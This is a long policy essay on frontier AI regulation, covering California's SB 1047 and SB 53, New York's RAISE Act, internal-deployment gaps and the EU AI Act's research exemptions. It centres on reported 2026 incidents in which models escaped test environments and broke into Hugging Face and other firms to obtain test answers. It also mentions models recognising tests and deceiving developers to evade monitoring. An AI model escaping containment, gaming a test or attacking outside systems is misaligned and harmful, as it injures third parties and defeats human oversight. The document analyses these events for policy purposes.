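A few companies train the most capable models, and thousands of businesses and millions of people use them. Bengio thought companies able to spend billions on a system should have to show that it was safe. He accepted a comparison with medicines and added bridges and trains. Wang and colleagues, who are generally sceptical of rules for models, also say developers should not escape responsibility, because they control the core components and have great market power.

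But developers cannot foresee everything. As Wang and colleagues note, the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan by phone. A hospital or an employer knows more about its own patients or applicants, but the developer is much better placed to protect the model's weights, test for hacking ability and stop a training run. This suggests that responsibility should depend on the harm, with developers responsible for abilities that are dangerous in many settings and businesses for how they use a model.

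### The Collingridge dilemma

Both sides were arguing about a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* in 1980. When a technology is new, a government can still change its course easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, businesses and the public depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars raised from untarred roads.

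SB 1047's early exemption made the mistake of acting too early, because it asked developers for knowledge they could gain only by training the model. Published weights are an extreme example of the risk of acting too late, since no later law can recall them. A later analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes a warning that measures based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, but that waiting for more evidence could leave society unprepared or make it impossible to reduce the risk at all.

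Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to reverse. By that standard, a duty to test and report is a fairly safe early rule. If the danger proves imaginary, the legislature can repeal the duty, and developers will have lost some time and money. Releasing a dangerous open model is much harder to reverse. But governments do not always repeal rules that have stopped being useful. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that emergency powers over AI would grow permanently, though they note that the United States eventually rolled back its restrictions on encryption software.

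Only parts of SB 1047 could have been revised without new legislation. Each developer would have written its own protocol and could have revised it as knowledge improved. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million condition. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of 2024 prices, $100 million would have bought about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, so the agency could have cut the compute threshold tenfold without covering any more models. The committee had foreseen that cheaper computing might require new legislation, but the $100 million condition would have limited the agency from the start.

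### The arguments after 2025 and 2026

Newsom's doubts about the threshold have held up well. SB 1047 would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 models because they fell below its threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Newsom had small, specialised models in mind, but these were general-purpose models from a leading company, which the bill's supporters would certainly have wanted it to cover. This evidence counts against the bill's method of identifying dangerous models, but it does not show that a law should wait until release.

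Several other objections also concern the form of a rule. Wang and colleagues describe how EU law on genetically modified crops applied to one laboratory technique, so seed producers switched to chemicals and radiation, which can produce similar crops with comparable or greater risks. AI developers could similarly avoid a compute threshold by finding methods the law does not count. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI agents, takes the danger of human extinction seriously but would base regulation on the sequences of actions that an agent carries out autonomously. Such a rule could apply equally to internal use and to products.

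The objection that the risks are speculative is weaker than it was, especially for cyberattacks, given Astra's hacking ability and the cryptographic flaws that unreleased models have exposed. In the summer of 2026, models escaped from test environments and broke into outside systems. Narayanan and Kapoor had expected organisations to notice bad behaviour before trusting a system with anything important, but that safeguard does not help if the system does damage during the test. Still, nobody has observed anything close to an irreversible loss of control, and an escape that engineers discover and stop is also consistent with the view that keeping control of AI is an engineering problem.

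Confidence in testing has also fallen, because models now recognise more often that they are being tested. This supports the doubts of Wang and colleagues, who would regulate uses, and of Cohen and colleagues, who would ban the most dangerous agents. The problem would have weakened SB 1047's risk assessments, but it would have had less effect on the bill's requirements for security, shutdown and incident reports, because these did not depend on predicting how a model would behave.

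The evidence from Europe about the burden on developers is mixed. Most of the relevant companies have signed the EU's Code of Practice and so accepted limits close to those in SB 1047, which suggests that large developers can operate under such a rule. Meta, which built much of its AI strategy on publishing weights, refused to sign. Its refusal doesn't prove that the code is unworkable for open models, but the concern about those models remains the most serious objection about burden.

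The case for stronger public defences also still holds. If training keeps getting cheaper, limits on release will give defenders less and less time to prepare. But defenders need to know what new models can do, and the companies' own testers learn this first. A duty to report dangerous abilities before release would help the defences that Kapoor and Narayanan want, without giving officials the power to block a model. They ask anyone who wants stronger powers to say in advance where those powers would stop, for example whether the government would have to approve every new release. SB 1047 was clear on this point because it required no licence or approval. Cohen and colleagues' proposal would go much further, and its supporters would have to justify banning systems whose danger, by their own account, tests are unlikely to reveal.

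## California and New York rules on models used inside the developer

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened a group of experts to propose another way of regulating frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Senator Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, and which took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, closely resembles SB 53. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

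The California and New York laws mainly require large developers to write safety plans, follow them and tell officials about serious risks. Neither law bans the use or release of dangerous models, which SB 1047 would have done, but several of the duties cover models that a developer never releases.

### What the definitions cover

The two laws share their main definitions almost word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California text, which defines a frontier model as a foundation model "trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates,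 had "annual gross revenues in excess of five hundred million dollars" in the previous calendar year.

New York originally identified large developers by compute. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the amendment replaced this with the revenue test, which covers fewer companies. A startup below the revenue threshold that trained a frontier model with investors' money would still have to publish basic facts on release and report critical incidents. It would not need a safety framework or have to report on internal use. The main penalty clauses in both laws apply only to large frontier developers.

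In both laws, to "deploy" means to "make a frontier model available to a third party", for example to use, modify or copy. This excludes giving outsiders a model mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it. A model that only its developer's staff use is therefore not "deployed", however much they use it.

### Duties before and after release

The main duty that depends on deployment is the public transparency report. Every frontier developer must publish one by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, including the model's languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

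The California and New York laws also cover internal use by requiring large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework, which both laws call a frontier AI framework. It must explain how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally, including the risk that a model will get around human oversight. California's law requires the company to describe how it "approaches" these matters, while the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" them.

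Large developers must also send the state confidential summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In California the summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in New York they will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. Both laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

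Developers in both states must also report critical safety incidents, whether or not they have released the model. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Both states allow only 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Suppose the hypothetical developer has revenue above $500 million and plans a training run above the threshold. Both laws would cover it from January, when training starts, if some of the work took place in New York. Its framework would have to address internal use before its engineers began relying on the model in May, and from then on it would have to send the states its risk summaries. If it cancelled the September launch, it would not have to publish a transparency report, but its other duties would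 continue.

The two laws differ more in how officials find out about companies and what happens to those that disobey.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule that the state office accepts |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
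| Registration | None | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state |
| New whistleblower protections | For staff responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

New York requires large frontier developers to register with a statement that identifies the company, its offices in the state, its main owners and the people officials can contact. They must renew the statement at least every two years and share the cost of running the new state office. The law covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York, so it would not cover one that a company trained in Texas and used only in San Francisco.

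### Who can blow the whistle

Employees are often the only people outside management who know what an unreleased model can do. SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing a covered employee who tells the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk. The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) also requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates on any investigation. If an employee shows in court that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

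California's AI law limits its whistleblower protections to covered employees, defined as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed this group and weakened the safeguards that critics wanted. An engineer who notices a model disabling its monitoring while working on something else might not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of the law, but a model can be extremely dangerous without violating any law. New York's final law has no whistleblower protections. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* reports that earlier drafts included them, along with third-party audits.

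### A narrow definition of an incident

Both laws define four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm: unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that results in death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrably and materially increases catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

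The definition faced a major test in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked Hugging Face. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* for the news site Mission Local. Wiener told the site that Newsom should have kept to the original bill. The Chinese news site IT之家 blamed the compute threshold for the gap. But an intrusion that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would have been hard to fit into the definition whatever the model's size.

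SB 1047 might have covered a near miss, because the bill would have required developers to report a model acting without a user's request even if no one had been hurt. Such reports give officials a chance to act before a disaster.

### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

In their January 2026 paper, *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper compared California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act with the EU's rules and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They considered the two state laws the most explicit about internal use, but found the same three gaps in all four: unclear scope, checks that do not keep up with changing systems, and regulators who cannot find out which systems exist.

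#### When use becomes "extensive"

The California and New York laws require a company's framework to describe how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The laws' scope depends largely on the word "extensively", which neither law defines. It could refer to how many people use the model, for how long, how closely it is connected to other systems, or how much the company relies on its work.

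Internal use at the hypothetical developer grows gradually from May, so the company could reasonably say that extensive use began only in July and finish its review then. By that time, the model would have been working on the company's code for two months. If the company judged extensive use only by the number of users, it might never include a model that just a dozen researchers use, even if they let the model launch training runs, which could be the riskiest use.

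Kwon and Casper treat the word "extensively" as the threshold for regulating internal use generally, which goes a little too far. The word applies to the review before a decision, while the quarterly summaries and incident reports cover internal use of any extent. A company that interprets it narrowly can delay the review, but still has the other duties.

#### A January assessment in March

A company that sells a model has reasons to keep each version stable, because customers build products on it, but the company can change an internal model every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a model in January and then spends February fine-tuning it, connecting it to new tools and changing how staff use it. Each change seems too small to report, but by March the model may be able to do far more than it could in January.

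Suppose each day's work makes the model 2 percent better at finding security flaws. After 28 days it would be about 74 percent better (1.02²⁸ ≈ 1.74), though no single day's change would look important.

Kwon and Casper point out that the company itself decides when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures. Those disclosures are the transparency reports that accompany a release, so the statutes are even weaker for a model that stays in-house. The quarterly summary is the main scheduled check on such a model, and it may not help either. The company has to summarise "any assessment" of the risks from internal use. If its framework did not call for a new assessment after January, the March summary could accurately describe a version of the model that is no longer in use.

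Developers can also adapt an internal model into several versions for different jobs, and internal models can work together in ways that nobody tested. A rule that required reassessment after a fixed amount of further training, or whenever a model gained a new permission, would catch more of these changes than a rule that required it on a fixed schedule. The company would still track the training and permissions itself.

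#### Models that regulators do not know about

Customers and outside researchers never see an internal model, so officials have to rely on what the company tells them. Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem in which regulators need information to establish that a law covers a company, but cannot compel the company to provide it until they have established that.

New York's registration partly solves this because officials can see which companies to question, though not which models those companies are running. California has no register. Both states receive summaries without the underlying test results, and neither law sets up an independent way to check the summaries. By comparison, inspectors from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission work inside nuclear plants with live access to monitoring data, and drug companies submit their trial plans and results to regulators before and during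 testing.

### What follows the company and what follows the model

A large frontier developer's framework, summaries, incident reports and transparency reports cover only its frontier models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year fell below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. These duties would not apply to those models, even when Anthropic used them internally. Developers can voluntarily report incidents with smaller models. As compute thresholds have become less effective, the rules on internal use have therefore weakened as much as those on release.

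California's whistleblower rules apply to the company rather than to individual models. They protect covered staff at a frontier developer who report a catastrophic danger from any of its foundation models, including those below the threshold for a frontier model. New York's registration requirement also applies to the company, but only if it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state.

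California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. Only the legislature can change them, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency revise the compute threshold.

### Whether disclosure is enough

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, call SB 53 a "critical first step". They see disclosure as a way to ease the dilemma between acting too early and acting too late. Companies have most of the technical knowledge, so the law lets them design their own safeguards but makes them disclose what they are doing. Officials can then use what they learn to write better rules. (One of the writers has since joined Anthropic, and another now works at the state office that receives the reports.)

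Disclosure is a good place to start, particularly for internal use, because officials know so little about it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted the case for laws like SB 1047 but wanted transparency and incident reporting. SB 53 also turns some voluntary promises into legal duties. A company can be fined for ignoring its own published framework or misleading the public about how it follows it. Other states can learn from the results. CSIS describes the states as testing various approaches, and Illinois has since enacted a similar law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

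The case against the law is that officials have very little power to verify what companies say. An earlier version of SB 53 required annual third-party audits from 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow, according to *SB 53*, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of that version. The final law only requires each company to describe its approach to using outside assessors. The confidential summaries are exempt from public records requests, so journalists and researchers cannot check them either. A false statement is not a violation if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

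The fines are also small. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2 percent of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, the first penalty for a model that cost $100 million to train could have reached $10 million, though only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept much of this. They want California to get better at evaluating models, make sure that the state receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The disagreement is mostly about how long unverified summaries should be enough. Spending a few years learning from summaries is much harder to defend now that AI is speeding up its own development inside these companies, though it might have been reasonable when models improved slowly and did little of a company's own research. Waiting until 2030 for audits would also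 have been too slow.

PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on 8 December that California lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside the leading developers. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines two bills introduced on 7 December. He thinks AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. SB 27 goes much further. It would make developers wait before using new models for AI research and limit how much of their computing power they could devote to that research. This would regulate internal use directly, whereas SB 53 only requires companies to report on it.

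### Enforcement and federal pre-emption

Only California's attorney general can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53. The state's first anonymised report on incidents is due on 1 January 2027, the day New York's RAISE Act takes effect. New York's first report is due a year later.

Under both laws, if state officials decide that a federal incident-reporting requirement is at least as strict as their own, developers can comply with the federal requirement instead. New York would still require copies of the reports. SB 53 also overrides any rule on catastrophic risk from frontier developers that a city or county has adopted since the start of 2025.

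President Trump wants the federal government to override state AI laws, which lawyers call pre-emption. Executive Order 14365, which he signed in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Congress can pre-empt state law by passing a statute. Otherwise, the administration generally has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law.

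In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that its wording could override all three state laws on frontier developers. IAPP's *A view from DC* called the draft arguably stronger than the state laws, but noted that it relied entirely on private audits after training and gave no federal agency the power to veto a model.

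The sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It would set national standards for transparency, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The stated purpose of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is to oversee both the "development and deployment" of frontier AI. The bill ties coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments", according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. This test would not go out of date as training got cheaper, but it could miss a small company with an efficient method. Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in comments collected by Capitol Releases.

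As of December 2026, Congress had not overridden the state laws. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) noted that nobody had formally introduced the June draft, and that its three-year pre-emption could conflict with some of California's new proposals. H.R. 9925 will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to remain, but think the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

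## The 2026 test escapes and the EU research exemption

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computer systems. No customers were using the models, and the affected organisations had not agreed to take part in the tests. A rule that applies only from release is based on the assumption that a model can do little harm to outsiders before then. The EU AI Act might apply before release, depending on a few definitions and on two research exemptions that nobody had yet applied to an escaped model.

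### What the companies disclosed

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that some of its models had left an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards turned off. The models broke in to get the answers to the test. Hugging Face had already detected and stopped the intrusion, and had reported it to law enforcement by 16 July, according to The Record. Hugging Face dates the first action it could recover to 9 July, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI later found that the models had also got into four accounts on other services.

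The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July it reported three more incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The incidents involved three models, one for each organisation attacked, although some press reports describe a single model that attacked all three. The earliest incidents date from April. In the most serious case, a model reached a database containing several hundred rows of a real company's data. By the time it published, Anthropic had made contact with two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

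OpenAI's models defeated a barrier that was supposed to hold them. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing partner had left a connection open. Anthropic therefore considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. That may be fair to the models, although one of them recognised that its target was real and continued the attack. It does little to excuse the company, since a regulator could reasonably expect a developer to check whether a hacking test is connected to the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen the risk.

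### Which models were already on the market

One of the exemptions covers only testing that comes before release, so the status of each model matters.

| Model | Status | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Apparently on sale already | Whether the tested version, which had fewer safeguards, counts as the same model |
| Research prototype (OpenAI) | Never intended for release | Whether staff also used it for real work |
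| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | Released by the start of June | Whether the incident came before the release |
| Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | Released by the end of July | Whether the incident came before the release |
| Research test model (Anthropic) | Unreleased | Whether staff also used it for real work |

MLex (2026) described the OpenAI models as unreleased, but this seems true of only one of the two. OpenAI contrasted GPT-5.6 Sol with "an even more capable pre-release model", and added a week later that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Together, these statements imply that Sol was already on sale. OpenAI described the other model as an internal research prototype, which it has since deactivated.

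The order of events at Anthropic is less clear. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) places the incidents in "pre-deployment" testing, but Anthropic has not said whether each run took place before the model involved was released.

### Placing on the market and putting into service

Article 2(1) of the Act covers companies that place AI systems or general-purpose models on the EU market. It also covers companies that put AI *systems* into service in the EU, but it does not mention putting a *model* into service. Providers of models have the duties most relevant to an escape, which are to assess systemic risks and keep the model secure. The omission makes it very hard to apply those duties to a model that its developer has never sold.

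*Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Pistillo (2026), examines several ways around it. One is to read "placing on the market" broadly, so that it could cover a model that a company keeps to itself, although most people would not use the phrase that way. The Act defines the phrase as first making a system or model available on the EU market, which includes supplying it for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. A 2023 EU regulation on products linked to deforestation uses the same words about commercial activity, and there they include a trader's use of goods in its own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models also give use "for internal processes" as an example of placing a model on the market. Pistillo still has doubts about this reading, because it would leave very little difference between placing on the market and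 putting into service.

"Putting into service" fits internal deployment much better. Under Article 3(11), it includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union for its intended purpose". Suppose engineers at the hypothetical developer's Paris office start using the new model as a coding agent in May. The developer has arguably put the agent into service four months before the September launch.

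If all the engineers worked in California, this argument would fail, but Article 2(1)(c) might still apply. It covers foreign providers and users of an AI system when somebody uses the system's output in the EU. Pistillo's example is a company that runs an AI research system abroad and shares the results with its European staff. A lawyer might argue that an attack on a European company is also "output used in the Union", but that would be a strange reading of the phrase.

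These provisions cover the agent, which is a system. Under Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, the model inside it counts as placed on the market once the model's developer builds it into the developer's own system and puts that system into service. Pistillo finds this more persuasive than stretching the definition of the market, because a model on its own can do very little. It needs tools, permissions and an interface to write code or run experiments, and adding them makes it part of a system. The European Commission similarly explains in its guidance that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as an AI system.

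The models that attacked Hugging Face and the other organisations were working as agents, so they were almost certainly parts of systems. The Act covers them only if the companies also put those systems into service. Running a test is probably not using a system "for its intended purpose", unless the developer built it only for testing.

Under Recital 97, the duties on models also do not apply when a company uses its own model purely for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A coding agent that helps build the company's next commercial model might well be essential to a product. A hacking test affects nobody's rights if it stays inside the laboratory, but it may if the model gets into a database of real people's records. It would be odd for a company's duties to depend on whether an accident happened, since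 the duties are meant to prevent accidents.

### The exemptions for research and testing

Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company builds "specifically" for scientific research and development and uses for that "sole purpose". This wording excludes commercial models that the company's researchers also use, so the exemption would not cover OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5.

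It is harder to say whether the two research models qualify, because the Act does not define scientific research. Recital 25 treats "product-oriented" research separately, and Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, for the distinction. REACH defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. It puts product development in a separate category, even when the work is highly technical. Pistillo suggests that the AI equivalent of scientific research might be training a small model to behave deceptively to study how deception arises. Finding a way to use the company's AI chips more efficiently would be product research.

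By this standard, building a prototype more capable than anything its developer sells looks more like product development than scientific research, even if the company never planned to sell that model. And if scientific research requires controlled conditions, a developer whose model has just escaped has a weak claim to the exemption. But the comparison with REACH may not hold. Pistillo points out that some pure science is done on an enormous scale, as at the Large Hadron Collider, and that EU data protection law treats research broadly enough to include privately funded technological development.

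Article 2(8) is a bigger problem for the Commission because it excludes "any research, testing or development activity" that takes place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. Pistillo reads this exclusion as ending once a model is deployed, even internally. If the hypothetical developer's model escaped from a test in March, the test would be outside the Act, but if it escaped in June, after the Paris engineers had begun to rely on it, the Act would arguably apply.

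The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex reported in September that it was unclear how the exclusion applied to an escaped model. The wording seems better suited to trials that a developer deliberately runs outside the laboratory, though one could argue that a model attacking a real company's servers is in real-world conditions, whatever its developer intended. On that reading, an accident could turn a simulated test into a real-world one, and the developer would not know which rules applied until the test was over.

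### The best case for coverage

The Commission would have its strongest case with GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI was already selling the model in the EU on 9 July, a test that day came after its release, so Article 2(8) would not exclude it. The Article 55 duty to assess and reduce systemic risks covers a model's development, so running a hacking test without adequate containment could breach that duty, even though no customer ever had access to the tested version.

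A similar argument might apply to Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 even if the incidents happened before their release. As Pistillo notes, once the Act covers a model, the provider's duties extend to the model's whole life, including development. When Anthropic put these models on the market, it therefore needed a risk assessment that dealt properly with how it had developed and tested them. On this view, the Commission would be checking whether a company that sells a model had taken the dangers of testing it seriously, rather than regulating the test itself.

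The Commission may have this theory in mind. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The two research models are harder to cover. The Commission could argue from Recital 97 that the companies had already placed them on the market, but it would need evidence that staff had used them for real work before the incidents. Such use is common. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and cites METR's finding from early 2026 that the best internal models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones. But neither company has said whether it used its research model for anything except testing.

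The Commission can also appeal to the purpose of the law. At the end of July, it said in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* that the rules for the most advanced models address the risk of AI acting outside human control. Pistillo adds that if the Act covered internal systems but not the general-purpose models inside them, it would apply to a company's weaker in-house tools and leave out its most capable ones. EU lawmakers are unlikely to have wanted that.

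### The best case against

The simplest objection is that Article 2(8) excludes "any" testing before release, and that these were tests. Lawyers have made this point since the inquiries became public, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models in research, development or prototyping. Together, the two provisions suggest that lawmakers meant to exempt this stage.

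The argument from Recital 97 is also open to legal challenge. EU courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles but do not let a recital override one. Article 2(1) refers to putting systems into service and to placing models on the market, and a company could argue that lawmakers chose those words deliberately. Recital 97 partly supports the company, because under it the duties on models begin "once" a model is on the market. If Anthropic's incidents happened before it released the models, Anthropic could argue that it had no duty at the time, and that the Commission cannot create one afterwards by calling the test part of a risk assessment.

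This defence works well for a prototype that a company has only ever tested, but less well for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI could argue that a version with fewer safeguards was a separate, experimental model, but accepting that argument would let any developer avoid its duties by making a small change before each dangerous test.

There is also the practical objection that companies might run fewer tests, or make them too artificial to reveal much, if every test could lead to a fine. Developers run these tests to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and they turn safeguards off because safeguards would hide what it can do. This is a good reason not to require official approval for each test, but it does not justify opposing a duty to contain the tests. Anthropic itself concluded that test environments increasingly need the same security standards as any other system its models run in.

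The Act probably covers failures in how a company tests a model that it already sells, but probably not a prototype that the company has only tested. Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 fall between these two cases, and the dates of the incidents could determine whether the Act applies.

### The Commission's inquiries

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, three days after Anthropic's disclosure. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reported on 9 September that the Commission had already used these powers to request information from selected developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, confirmed the requests in an interview but did not name the recipients.

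The European Commission said it called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, on 9 October to discuss "incidents of loss of control of models". In her opening remarks, Virkkunen said the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world. One topic was whether companies ran their models in environments the models could not break out of. In a speech in Dublin on 14 October, she listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

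The same day, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin writes that the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

The first of these requests must have gone out by early September, because Virkkunen confirmed them in the interview a month before speaking of them in the past tense on 9 October. Some accounts date the requests to October, which could refer to additional requests to OpenAI and Anthropic or to the month when the companies' names came out. Virkkunen did not name either company in Dublin.

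On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. According to Stanciuc, the Commission had also asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, it had not announced a formal investigation.

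Opening a proceeding would not settle whether the Act applies. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* sets out the procedure, which lets the Commission get access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. The company can then see the file and respond in writing to preliminary findings before the Commission decides whether to fine it. The AI Office would have to do this with a small staff. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that 38 people worked in the office's AI safety team in July, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more posts across the office.

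Timing is another difficulty, because all the known intrusions happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine companies for breaching duties they already had. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, called this "an uncomfortable coincidence". OpenAI and Anthropic could object to being fined for something they did before fines were available. The Commission would have a safer case if it found that a company's risk assessment or security was still inadequate after 2 August.

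### What each outcome would mean

Even if the fine were small, a decision that the Act applies would legally require developers to contain dangerous tests and report serious incidents during testing to the AI Office. The scope of these duties would depend on the Commission's reasoning. If the Commission relied on the models being on sale, a developer could avoid these duties by moving its riskiest tests to models it never planned to sell. If the Commission relied on Recital 97, the Act would cover internal deployment generally, including the use of a model to build its successor. Either company could challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

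A broad ruling could also worry researchers who don't work on frontier models. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that researchers who publish their code or models alongside a conference paper may already be liable under the Act, despite its stated aim of not interfering with science. Most of them would never have the duties that apply to the most capable models, but a court that narrowed the research exemptions to reach OpenAI might also narrow them for universities unless it distinguished the two.

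If the Commission or a court decided that the Act does not apply, the Act would cover testing much as China's 2023 Measures do, with few or no duties until the developer releases the model or uses it internally. Victims could still go to the police, as Hugging Face did, or sue. But those remedies come after the damage, and Anthropic's case shows that victims may not know they have one. Before an incident, outsiders would depend mainly on the developers' own precautions, such as the reviews OpenAI has since introduced. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's Code of Practice, but the Commission would have little basis for enforcing the Code's promises about tests outside the Act.

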